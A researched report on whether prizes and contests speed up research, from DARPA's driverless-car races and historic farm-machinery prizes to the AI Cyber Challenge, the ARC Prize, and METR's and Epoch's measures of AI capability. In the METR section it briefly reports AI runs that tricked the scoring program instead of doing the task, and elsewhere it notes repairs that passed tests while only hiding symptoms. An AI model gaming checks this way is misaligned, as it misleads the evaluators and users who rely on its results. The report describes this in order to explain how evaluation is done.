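The third race added traffic, which the desert courses had lacked. On 3 November 2007, at the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California, vehicles had to cover 60 miles of streets and car parks while staying in lane, giving way at junctions, merging, parking and avoiding other cars. Some of those cars were competitors, and professional stunt drivers drove the rest. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that 150 DARPA officials judged the driving with copies of the California Driver Handbook.

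DARPA also changed how it funded teams for the 2007 race. Teams could apply for up to $1 million each in development money, in return for limited government rights to use the results (DARPA, 2006). Teams without a grant could receive $50,000 for reaching the semi-finals and $100,000 for reaching the final. According to The Future of Things' *DARPA's Urban Challenge 2007*, 11 groups received development funding, so the total could have reached $11 million, about three times the prize money. Because the 2007 race was partly an ordinary research programme, its results are weaker evidence for prizes than those of 2005.

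Eighty-nine teams applied, 35 reached the semi-finals and 11 started the final. MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) reports that five dropped out in the first three hours, including the Oshkosh truck, which nearly hit a building, and a vehicle that waited too long at a traffic circle. In the fifth hour, MIT's car was overtaking Cornell's, which had stopped in the road, when Cornell's started moving again and hit MIT's, causing no damage. Both cars finished, as did four others.

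Carnegie Mellon's Boss finished in just over four hours and won the $2 million first prize, which was judged on time and driving quality. Stanford came second and Virginia Tech third.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Finalists | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Course | 142 miles, desert | 132 miles, desert | 60 miles, mock city |
| Finishers | 0 | 5, four within the time limit | 6 |
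| Best result | 7.4 miles | 6 hours 53 minutes | just over 4 hours |
| Prizes paid | none | $2 million | $3.5 million |

### From the races to driverless taxis

The most influential piece of hardware came from a team that finished twelfth. In 2005 Digital Auto Drive, by then called Team DAD, returned with a rotating lidar that had 64 sensors and scanned in every direction. Its truck covered only 26 miles, but Velodyne, a company owned by team co-founder David Hall, developed the lidar into a product. By the Urban Challenge, the Velodyne unit was taking more than a million distance measurements a second. Urmson writes that it allowed real-time modelling with a precision that had previously been difficult, if not impossible. Publishing only the winner's time would have left out this contribution, but DARPA had highlighted it in its report to Congress, with a photograph.

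Google also drew on people from the races when it started its self-driving car project in 2009. Thrun led the project, and Urmson joined from Carnegie Mellon. It used much of what had worked in the races: detailed maps, a mixture of lidar, cameras and radar, and machine learning. The project later became the company Waymo.

In October 2025 Buntz reported that Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. By the end of June that year, its cars had driven 96 million miles with no one at the wheel. Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had passed 11 million rides in total. Velodyne's lidar cost $75,000 in 2007, while comparable sensors now cost a few hundred dollars.

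### Did the contest cause the progress?

DARPA told Congress in 2004 that without the contest, "it is doubtful there would be much progress without substantial new investment" in vehicles for difficult terrain. People often leave out the condition about new investment, which makes DARPA seem to say that progress would have been impossible without the contest. DARPA was also judging its own programme, in a report that explained why it meant to hold a second race.

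The research had a long history by then. In the 1980s DARPA funded the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which *Challenges as catalysts* (Hind, van der Vlist and Kanderske, 2024) describes as covering 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds at its first public demonstration, or about 2 miles per hour. DARPA closed the project in 1988 amid complaints that it had become "demo-driven" and that public shows were crowding out development. By then Carnegie Mellon had begun its own vehicle, Navlab. According to Urmson, by 1997 vehicles using RALPH, a system that applied neural networks, could drive thousands of miles on roads. Much of the road research then faded as funders turned to military uses.

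The leading teams of 2005 drew on this work. DARPA had funded Thrun's research for more than eight years before the race, and the rule against federal money applied only to preparing for the contest. In *Robots in the Desert*, David Patterson, then president of the Association for Computing Machinery, traced Stanley's success to a mapping method that Thrun and others had published in 2002. He saw the race as an argument for funding universities, whose teams took the first three places. In *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, Kay (2011) notes that the contest was only a small share of DARPA's research on autonomous vehicles. The prize was cheap partly because earlier grants had paid for the basic science.

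There is a strong case that the contest caused the progress in desert driving. The best distance rose from 7.4 miles to 132 in nineteen months. Cheaper parts also helped, but they cannot explain that rise, because the commercial satellite receivers, radar and computers that most teams used in 2004 were already on sale before the first race. DARPA described the contest as largely a software race. Stanford had a complete prototype running by December 2004 and then drove it for hundreds of miles in the desert. It is hard to see who would have paid for that testing without a race to enter, or why dozens of other teams would have done the same work at the same time.

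The case for crediting the contest is weaker for the taxis. Waymo has depended on many years of company money and on more maps and driving data than any contest team could have gathered. Google was already interested in mapping and machine learning, and might have started a car project without the races. But the contest gave it experienced people, a much better sensor and a public demonstration that the idea was not absurd. Tether thought the demonstration mattered most, because once someone shows that a thing can be done, others try to do it better.

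The races most likely brought driverless taxis forward by some years, but there is no good way to tell how many. A decade later, DARPA (2014) itself accepted that the effects were not easy to quantify.

### What happened to the 2015 goal

The armed forces did not come close to replacing a third of their ground combat vehicles with unmanned ones by Congress's 2015 deadline. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes* quotes DARPA's assessment that the Urban Challenge had made battlefield deployment possible by that deadline. But in 2014, DARPA's examples of the military results were an unmanned version of Oshkosh's truck and continuing development work for the Marine Corps.

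SPIE's 2019 article *DARPA Challenges Drive Dual-Use Innovation* concedes that the goal "may have proven elusive". In it, Timothy Grayson, who had worked on the first race and was by then a DARPA office director, explains why a good driverless truck is not enough. The truck has to connect to several command systems with different designs, some of which took decades to build, and soldiers in the convoy need training to work alongside it, neither of which the races tested.

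The contest's target also differed from Congress's. DARPA chose the 2005 route to represent resupply missions, while Congress had asked for unmanned combat vehicles, so an army with a driverless supply fleet could still have missed Congress's goal.

### What the results told forecasters

A forecaster who relied on the 2004 race would have been badly wrong about 2005. Patterson, an eminent computer scientist, was surprised that so many teams did so well. The scoring was part of the reason, since one serious fault ended a run and a team had to avoid such faults for all 132 miles to finish.

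Suppose that a vehicle has the same chance, p, of a run-ending fault in every mile. Its chance of finishing is then

(1 − p)¹³².

If p is 10%, the vehicle will typically fail within the first ten miles, as in 2004, and its chance of finishing is about one in a million. That chance rises to only 7% if p falls to 2%, but to 52% if p falls to 0.5%. Steady improvement in reliability can therefore look like no progress followed by sudden success. Faults per mile would have been a better measure of progress than the number of finishers.

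Even the distances are hard to compare, because the courses differed. The 2004 track became much steeper and narrower after about five miles, and the four vehicles that got that far all stopped within the next two and a half miles. The 2005 route began on a dry lake bed and didn't reach the mountain road at Beer Bottle Pass until near the end. A vehicle that could handle flat desert but not mountain roads would have gone about 7 miles on the first course and perhaps more than 100 on the second.

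The successes of 2005 and 2007 were just as poor a guide to commercial service. The six finishers of the Urban Challenge drove about 360 miles between them, with one collision. Even a perfect record over that distance would only have ruled out, with 95% confidence, an accident rate above one in 120 miles. At the time, there was roughly one death for every 70 million miles driven on American roads. No race could have shown whether a car was anywhere near that standard, and most of the work that remained after 2007 was closing the gap between the two figures.

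Some people at the Urban Challenge accurately judged how soon the technology would be used. MIT Technology Review reported a consensus that it would reach farming, mining and space vehicles within a few years, but that fully autonomous consumer cars were "at least a decade away". Driverless trucks have since hauled billions of tonnes of ore. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, thirteen years after the race. The National Research Council's pessimism about 2015 also proved correct, although it predated all three races.

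## When do prizes and contests speed up research?

The Grand Challenge was a famous success, but prizes that attract nobody rarely become famous, so economists have studied records of thousands of awards and contests to judge prizes more generally. They found that prizes are good at attracting entrants. Whether entrants invent more than they would have without a prize is harder to show, and depends on the problem and the rules.

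### A century of farm machinery

One of the longest records of such prizes comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which rewarded new farm machinery. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) covers the Society's 98 annual shows between 1839 and 1939, at which 15,032 inventions competed and the judges made 1,986 awards. The Society usually announced its prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the entries. They ran reaping machines on working farms at harvest time and measured how hard horses had to pull each plough. The prize money was typically about a third of the price of a single machine, and much of the reward was the Society's endorsement, which winners could advertise.

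To see whether the prizes led to new inventions, the economists compared them with British patents. From 1856 to 1872 the Society followed a fixed three-year rotation: machines for tillage and drainage, then for growing and harvesting crops, then for preparing crops for market and food for cattle. This made the comparison more reliable, because the Society wasn't picking each year's field based on where inventors were already busy. New ideas were unlikely to arrive on the same three-year cycle, so extra patents in a field's prize year probably came from the prizes.

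Over the whole century, doubling the prize money was associated with 7% more entries, and each extra medal with 12% more. The effect on patents was weaker. In the rotation years, doubling the money raised the number of patents by less than 1%, while an extra medal raised it by about 8%. For patents whose owners later paid a £50 renewal fee, a rough sign of quality, an extra medal raised the number by about 18%.

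A prize can also merely pull inventors away from other work. Brunt and colleagues found that inventors who appear repeatedly in the records were no more likely to switch to a new type of machine when the Society offered a prize for it. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the shows, perhaps because the whole trade learned from the prizes which problems mattered. Brunt and colleagues concluded in the working paper that redirected effort could not explain the increase, but in the journal version a year later (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) they accepted that redirection explained part of it.

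The patent results should be read with some caution. The effect appears only in the rotation years, and over the full century it was indistinguishable from zero. This is puzzling because, if the Society had been following busy fields, the effect should have looked larger outside the rotation years. The economists' explanation is that the rotation gave inventors more notice. Some of the extra patents may also cover ideas that already existed, since an inventor who is about to show a machine in public has a new reason to patent it.

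*Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850, is less favourable to prizes. Inventors of commercially valuable items usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. At first the Society of Arts refused to reward patented inventions, whereas the agricultural society accepted them, so its entrants could have both a patent and a prize. Similarly, developers with something valuable to sell may stay away from modern contests that require winners to publish their code.

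### How many entrants?

Much of economic theory implies that sponsors should keep contests small, in some models as small as two entrants, because people try less hard when they are unlikely to win. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested this on TopCoder, a site where programmers compete to solve short problems. The site split each event's entrants into groups of at most 20, and every group in a division had 75 minutes for the same three problems. Some groups ended up smaller than others, partly because some people signed up but didn't appear. The result was 9,661 small contests whose size varied more or less by chance.

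Each additional rival lowered the average score by about five points, on problems typically worth 250 to 1,000 points. The best score in the group hardly changed overall, but the effect depended on the type of problem. Each extra rival lowered the best score by about 5.5 points when a problem drew on one area of knowledge and had a standard solution, but raised it by about 2 points when the problem combined several areas and the right approach was unclear.

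This happens because a bigger field gives the sponsor more chances of an exceptional entry. Suppose that each of 15 entrants has an independent 5% chance of finding one. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%.

If 15 entrants each have an independent 5% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 54%. With 20 entrants it is about 64%. The five extra rivals may discourage everyone, but the sponsor is worse off only if each entrant's chance falls below about 3.8%. If all the entrants use the same standard method, however, their chances are not independent and the extra attempts add little.

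The gain of 2 points is small, and nearly all the groups had between 15 and 20 members. A research contest can also take two years and a lot of a team's own money, so discouragement could matter much more than in a 75-minute contest. But the people most likely to win may not be the ones who get discouraged. Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues (2013), in *Performance Responses to Competition Across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments*, studied 2,796 contestants in 774 contests with random assignment. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better.

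### American federal competitions

*Federal Prize Competitions* (Crawford and Wulkan, 2021) reviewed 814 competitions that US federal agencies ran from 2010 to 2020. The agencies offered about $243 million in prizes, roughly 0.02% of federal spending on research and development over the period. Only 71 of the competitions, with $21 million in prizes, concerned AI, although the yearly number rose from 2 to 17. The total also includes 182 competitions for creative work such as designs and multimedia, which were not research contests in the usual sense.

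The review, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that competitions do better when the prize reflects the work involved, when winners have a quick route to a government purchase, and when entrants gain access to professional networks. This evidence is weaker than the economists' because it comes from selected cases, often relies on the agencies' own accounts, and includes no comparison with grants of the same size.

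The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for other agencies, offered just $20,000 for software that could spot unacceptable terms in licence agreements, and got three products it could license. The Food and Drug Administration ran a contest to detect errors in reports of side effects. Before buying anything, it learned that AI could reduce its analysts' workload but could not replace their experience.

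DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016 was far more expensive. Seven machines defended software on a purpose-built network, competing to find and fix flaws fastest. DARPA spent about $9 million on prizes, including $750,000 for each finalist to build its system. The Defense Department then gave the winning team an $8 million contract to develop its machine, Mayhem, for production and, in 2020, another $45 million to deploy it. Developing and deploying Mayhem cost nearly six times as much as the prizes.

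### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to the subject in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. This time, teams had to build systems that could find and repair flaws without human help in real, widely used open-source software, including programs that hospitals and infrastructure depend on. A semi-final in August 2024 reduced 42 teams to seven.

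Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the final, which lasted about 143 hours. The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real programs. They modelled most of these on past flaws but wrote them afresh, so that AI models could not have seen the answers in training. Some of the software had no planted flaws and was included only to test whether the systems would find real ones. Each team received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models.

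The scoring favoured what a programmer maintaining the software would find useful:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof that a flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| Working repair | 3 to 6 |
| Correct verdict on another tool's security alert | 0.5 to 1 |
| Report linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

For the first three, a last-minute submission earned half as many points as an immediate one. Inaccurate submissions also reduced a team's score, but only slightly unless there were many. A team half of whose submissions on a project were correct lost 6% of its points for that project. DARPA wanted to discourage spam without penalizing experimentation.

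Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. The American company Trail of Bits won $3 million for second place, and Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, won $1.5 million for third. All seven finalists had to release their systems as open source.

#### What the systems found

The teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). Rates of 77% and 61% are also in circulation because DARPA first put the total at 70, then corrected it. The teams repaired 80% of the flaws they found, although DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) mistakenly gives that share as 68%.

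In the semi-final, the corresponding rates were 37% and 25%. Both sets of figures combine all the teams' results, so they overstate what a buyer could expect from any one system.

The teams' systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 flaws and 11 repairs, and arranged for the programs' maintainers to be told privately. Zhang and colleagues, who had the full competition records, count 25 flaws, of which the systems repaired 12. Each of the seven systems found at least one, and these findings are the best evidence that the systems could do something useful outside the test.

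DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compared this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw. This comparison favors the automated systems. According to Zhang and colleagues, the winning team used about $103,000 of its computing and model budgets, which is nearly $2,000 for each of the 53 software projects in the final, so DARPA's "task" must be much smaller than a project. Neither figure includes the two years of work spent building the systems.

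#### Reliability decided the ranking

Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, Trail of Bits 219.4 and Theori 210.7. Much of Team Atlanta's lead came late in the contest, after both rivals' systems had stopped working. Another team's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed. Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions. Without that penalty, it would have come second and won $1.5 million more.

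Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic methods would have finished in the top three. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, Team Atlanta, so they have an interest in praising reliability. But the rival systems did stop showing activity in the competition's logs, and the researchers also report failures in Team Atlanta's system.

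#### The contest or better AI models?

General-purpose language models improved a great deal between the semi-final and the final, so the contest was not the only cause of the rise from 37% to 86%. Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much each contributed. After the final, they ran simple tools on the same 63 flaws under ideal conditions. A standard automated testing method that uses no language model found 34 of them. Two simple repair programs, both using a model that Anthropic had released in February 2025, repaired 36 between them when given a demonstration of each flaw. One of these programs, Claude Code, a general coding product not designed specifically for security, repaired 33.

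The contest systems found 22 flaws that the standard method missed, and the researchers credit most of these finds to language models. The systems also repaired 43 flaws. Simple programs using a commercial model could also repair 27 of these once something else had found them, but neither program could repair the other 16. The contest systems failed to repair nine flaws that at least one of the simple programs could.

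General-purpose models therefore probably account for most of the individual finds and repairs that older tools could not make. The teams contributed some of the harder repairs and, more importantly, systems that could run unattended for days. The contest gave the teams a reason to build these systems, and its three unscored rehearsals let them find out what broke.

Even this division is rough. The teams could use models other than the one in the comparison, and they had much larger budgets in the final than in the semi-final. DARPA had also changed the rules to let teams earn points for repairing flaws that only their rivals had demonstrated. Running the same simple system in both rounds would have shown how much of the gain came from the models alone, but nobody did this. Zhang and colleagues recommend that organisers enter such a baseline in future. It would be cheap, as their own repair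 tests cost only $341 in model fees, and one person checked the results by hand in two weeks.

People had to check the repairs because the automatic tests missed many incorrect ones. When they read the code, they found that none of Claude Code's repairs were correct for 38% of the flaws where at least one repair had passed every test. For the other program, the figure was 46%. Some of the incorrect repairs hid the symptom without fixing the fault, and others changed what the software did.

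### Prizes with a limit on computing

The ARC Prize limits entrants to modest computers and requires them to publish their code to win. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. Frieder reports that entries to the ARC-AGI-3 track in 2026 had nine hours on a single graphics card. Companies testing their models outside the contest had no such limit.

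| Year | Benchmark | Winning entry | Company models outside the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | 75.7% to 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | 37.6% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | benchmark already saturated by March 2026 |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, standard scaffold); 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, special setup) |

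The two columns come from different hidden puzzles, so small gaps between them mean little. But it is fairly clear that companies usually reached a given level first, at much greater cost, and the contest later produced a cheap version that anyone could copy. The Decoder described ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated when the 2026 contest began, more than eight months before Chen's winning score.

ARC-AGI-3 is a partial exception. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% cost $26,000 to produce. Three months later, the contest winner scored higher using one graphics card, although by then OpenAI's models were solving nearly all of the benchmark with their own setup.

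It is uncertain how much of this progress the prize caused, for the same reason as in the AI Cyber Challenge. The 2025 winners, two NVIDIA researchers, adapted a small model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). A year later, Frieder's highly ranked entry used an open model with 176 billion, which the team had compressed to fit the permitted hardware. Somebody else had trained that model, and without it the jump from 24% would surely have been smaller. Frieder stresses that the result came from many design and training choices rather than one. The hardware limits encouraged work such as this compression, which a company with plenty of computers needs less.

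The open-source rule led the team with the highest score in 2024, 55.5%, to give up the prize rather than publish its method, much as inventors had once bypassed the Royal Society of Arts. But it also let the other entrants start the next year from the winners' code. In 2026, four teams passed the 85% needed to unlock the grand prize, and Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source and can run offline.

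The foundation also pays for ideas that don't get the top score. In 2025 the best paper earned $50,000, twice as much as the best score. It described a network with only 7 million parameters that scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, far below the winning 24%, so a contest that paid only for scores would not have rewarded it. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the number of papers rose from 47 to 90 that year, while the number of contest entries hardly changed.

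The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize works similarly. XTX Markets, a trading firm, set it up in 2023 with $10 million. Half the money is for the first openly shared model to reach gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and smaller prizes reward progress along the way. Entrants' systems attempt 50 unpublished problems with limited computing power, which in the second round was five hours on four graphics processors.

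The winners solved 29 of the 50 problems in 2024 and 34 of 50 harder problems in 2025. In a separate test without the hardware limit, an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 47 of 50 problems from the 2025 contest. In July 2025, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad itself, but the prize requires models to be shared openly, which neither company had done. The contest's clearest contribution has been shared training data. The 2024 winner, a non-profit called Numina, released about 860,000 problems with solutions, and other open projects have trained models on them.

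### AI in a human contest

Some contests show what AI can do even though they weren't designed to. In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems forecast the same real events. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the first win by an AI. In such a contest, the human entrants provide a baseline, and no system can have seen the answers in training because the events have not happened yet.

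But first place is a noisy measure of skill, because the winner among many entrants has usually been lucky as well as good. Comparing teams is a better measure of typical skill. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. So the best AI systems are now about as good as professionals, but the Cup doesn't show that they are better.

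### Contest, grant or contract?

A contest is most useful when anyone can check the result and success is slightly out of reach. In 1877 the Royal Agricultural Society offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves of corn. It tested the entries in a field and withheld the medal because none worked well enough. An improved American machine won it the next year. The ARC Prize's 85% target went unclaimed in 2025, but four teams passed it in 2026. In both cases, as in the Mojave Desert, the sponsor got its result by keeping the goal and running the contest again after the first failure.

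Frequent rounds have other benefits. The AI Cyber Challenge's rehearsals exposed faults in the organisers' equipment as well as the teams' systems. In 2026 the ARC Prize added prizes halfway through the contest for the best open-source entries, which gave everyone else a few months to build on those entries.

Open entry makes sense when nobody knows which approach will work. The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge ranged from a system with eight different repair programs to one that relied mostly on traditional testing, and DARPA could not have known in advance which would work. The TopCoder results suggest that when experts already agree on the method, having many entrants mostly discourages them, so a contract with one competent supplier is probably the better choice.

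Entry also has to be affordable, or the contest will measure entrants' budgets. To address this, the ARC Prize limits how much computing each entrant can use, while DARPA paid for the computing in its AI Cyber Challenge. The limit costs the sponsor less, but it rules out methods that need a lot of computing, and some of those were the first to solve ARC-AGI-2.

Grants are better for work that may not produce results for a decade. No team could have funded Thrun's earlier research, or the laboratory work behind AlphaFold, in the hope of winning a prize. Crawford and Wulkan want more federal competitions to supplement long-term research funding, not replace it.

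Contracts suit the work that follows a win better than prizes do. The AI Cyber Challenge's systems ran on large cloud budgets, so a volunteer who maintains an open-source program can't easily use them, even if they are free. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes to help teams fit their systems into real software, far less than the $53 million in contracts that followed Mayhem's win. Contracts also suit work that a machine can't fully check. A sponsor that pays for software repairs based on an automatic score will pay for some that are wrong, so it needs people to read the code before anyone relies on it.

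## How is AI capability tracked over many years?

A contest lasts a few months, and its organisers usually make the next one harder. Tracking AI progress over ten years therefore requires a record that stays comparable throughout. Two projects tried to create one in 2017 by collecting benchmark results. More recent projects have built their own scales. METR's time horizon measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score.

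### The record-keepers of 2017

In June 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, asked what the ratio of hype to real progress in AI was. No single place listed the best results on AI benchmarks, so Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser of EFF started the AI Progress Measurement project, a public notebook of problems, benchmarks and published scores, with charts of how the scores had changed. It covered games, images, language and speech, and also listed problems that nobody had a good way to measure yet. Anyone could submit a missing result.

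A record like this is useful only while someone updates it, and EFF stopped after a few years. Papers with Code, a website that ranked published results on thousands of benchmarks, imported EFF's data. Meta, which owned the site, closed it in July 2025.

Stanford University's AI Index has lasted longer. Its first report, in November 2017, warned that without data people were "flying blind" in their conversations and decisions about AI. It recorded benchmark scores in areas such as image recognition and translation, as well as activity in the field. For example, the number of AI papers published each year had risen more than ninefold since 1996, and venture investment in American AI start-ups had risen sixfold since 2000. Such counts are easy to continue for decades, but they measure effort and enthusiasm rather than capability, and a bubble can also drive up investment.

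The Index has come out almost every year since, but its benchmarks keep changing. The 2024 edition reported that AI had saturated ImageNet and two well-known language tests. The 2025 edition followed three harder benchmarks that researchers had introduced in 2023. The best score on one of them, SWE-bench, rose from 4.4% to 71.7% within a year. As a result, the editions together mostly show short trends, each on a different test.

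### Why one benchmark is not enough

Each benchmark covers a limited range of ability, so it can fail to show even a large difference between two models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two early language models, GPT and GPT-2. Both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, although o3 is more capable.

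Scores can also mislead within a benchmark's range. If a model's ability rises by the same amount every year and its score follows the usual S-shaped curve, its yearly scores might be 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. A chart of these scores would seem to show a breakthrough in the middle and a slowdown at the end, even though the model improved steadily.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI capability by the length of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR introduced the measure in a March 2025 paper.

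METR needs a set of tasks with a wide range of lengths. Version 1.1 of its suite, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest less than 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. Many tasks are similar, so METR groups them into families and reduces the weight of large families. For example, a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

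People then do the tasks while being timed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task's length is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about four people typically attempted each task. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid human times, often because too few people succeeded.

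Next, the AI attempts each task six to eight times, with a scaffold that METR has adjusted on a separate, smaller set of tasks. Reviewers look for runs where the AI tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and change the score where necessary. The process takes at least a week or two for each model.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

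ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the log-odds are about 1.39. A 50% chance means even odds, so the log-odds are 0. The number α reflects how good the AI is, and β sets how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Take an AI with α = 6 and β = 0.8, and measure t in minutes. At even odds the left-hand side is 0, so

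t = 2^(α/β) = 2^7.5 ≈ 181 minutes.

For an 80% chance, the left-hand side is ln 4, so

t = 2^((α − ln 4)/β) ≈ 54 minutes.

The same curve gives a chance of success for a task of any length:

| Human time for the task | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% |
| 54 minutes | 80% |
| 181 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 24% |
| 30 hours | 7% |

It also implies a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

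### What a three-hour horizon means

A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human three hours. People often misread it as meaning that the AI can work unattended for three hours, but AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

An AI that succeeds on 50% of attempts at three-hour tasks often succeeds every time on some of those tasks and fails every time on others. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. An AI's attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if repeated runs were independent. Running the AI again therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

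The people in METR's tests were also new to each task, whereas most professionals know their own project well. METR compares these participants to new hires or freelancers, and says its measured times are probably longer than an expert would need in their normal job.

### The trend

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. In its 2025 paper, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The curve-fitting does not use release dates, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

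Recent growth has been faster, but the exact rate depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. The older suite of 170 tasks had given 165 days for the same period. The horizon grows 4.6-fold in a year at the older estimate and 6.9-fold at the newer one. Most of the difference came from the change of tasks, which lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new suite is better, but says it probably measures a slightly different trend.

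### The ceiling

By early 2026, few of the tasks used to measure the best models were still too hard for them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Version 1.1 had more long tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those.

A saturated suite can't show where an AI's success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends on extrapolating the fitted curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, calls the suite "nearly saturated" and advises against taking the 12 hours literally. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and added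 a warning to the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded with a harder set of tasks and published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that the exponential trend continues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. Models were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

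Estimates can be compared safely only between models tested on the same tasks. GPT-4's estimate fell by as much as 57% when METR last changed its tasks, so the increase from 16 hours in May to a working week in November should not be read as a growth rate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's approach is to join existing benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch and Google DeepMind, set out the method, and Google DeepMind paid for the work. It borrows from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks together. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

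score = σ(αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

In the 2025 paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts that GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 would score 88% on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3.

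Epoch uses a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the models' benchmark scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The gaps matter less than one might expect because the benchmarks have models in common. If some models have taken both an easy test and a medium one, and others have taken both the medium one and a hard one, the medium test puts all three on the same scale. Epoch can therefore compare GPT-4 with a 2026 model without needing a test that suits both.

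The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The paper sets zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, while Epoch's published index uses larger numbers and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 50% better than one that scores 100.

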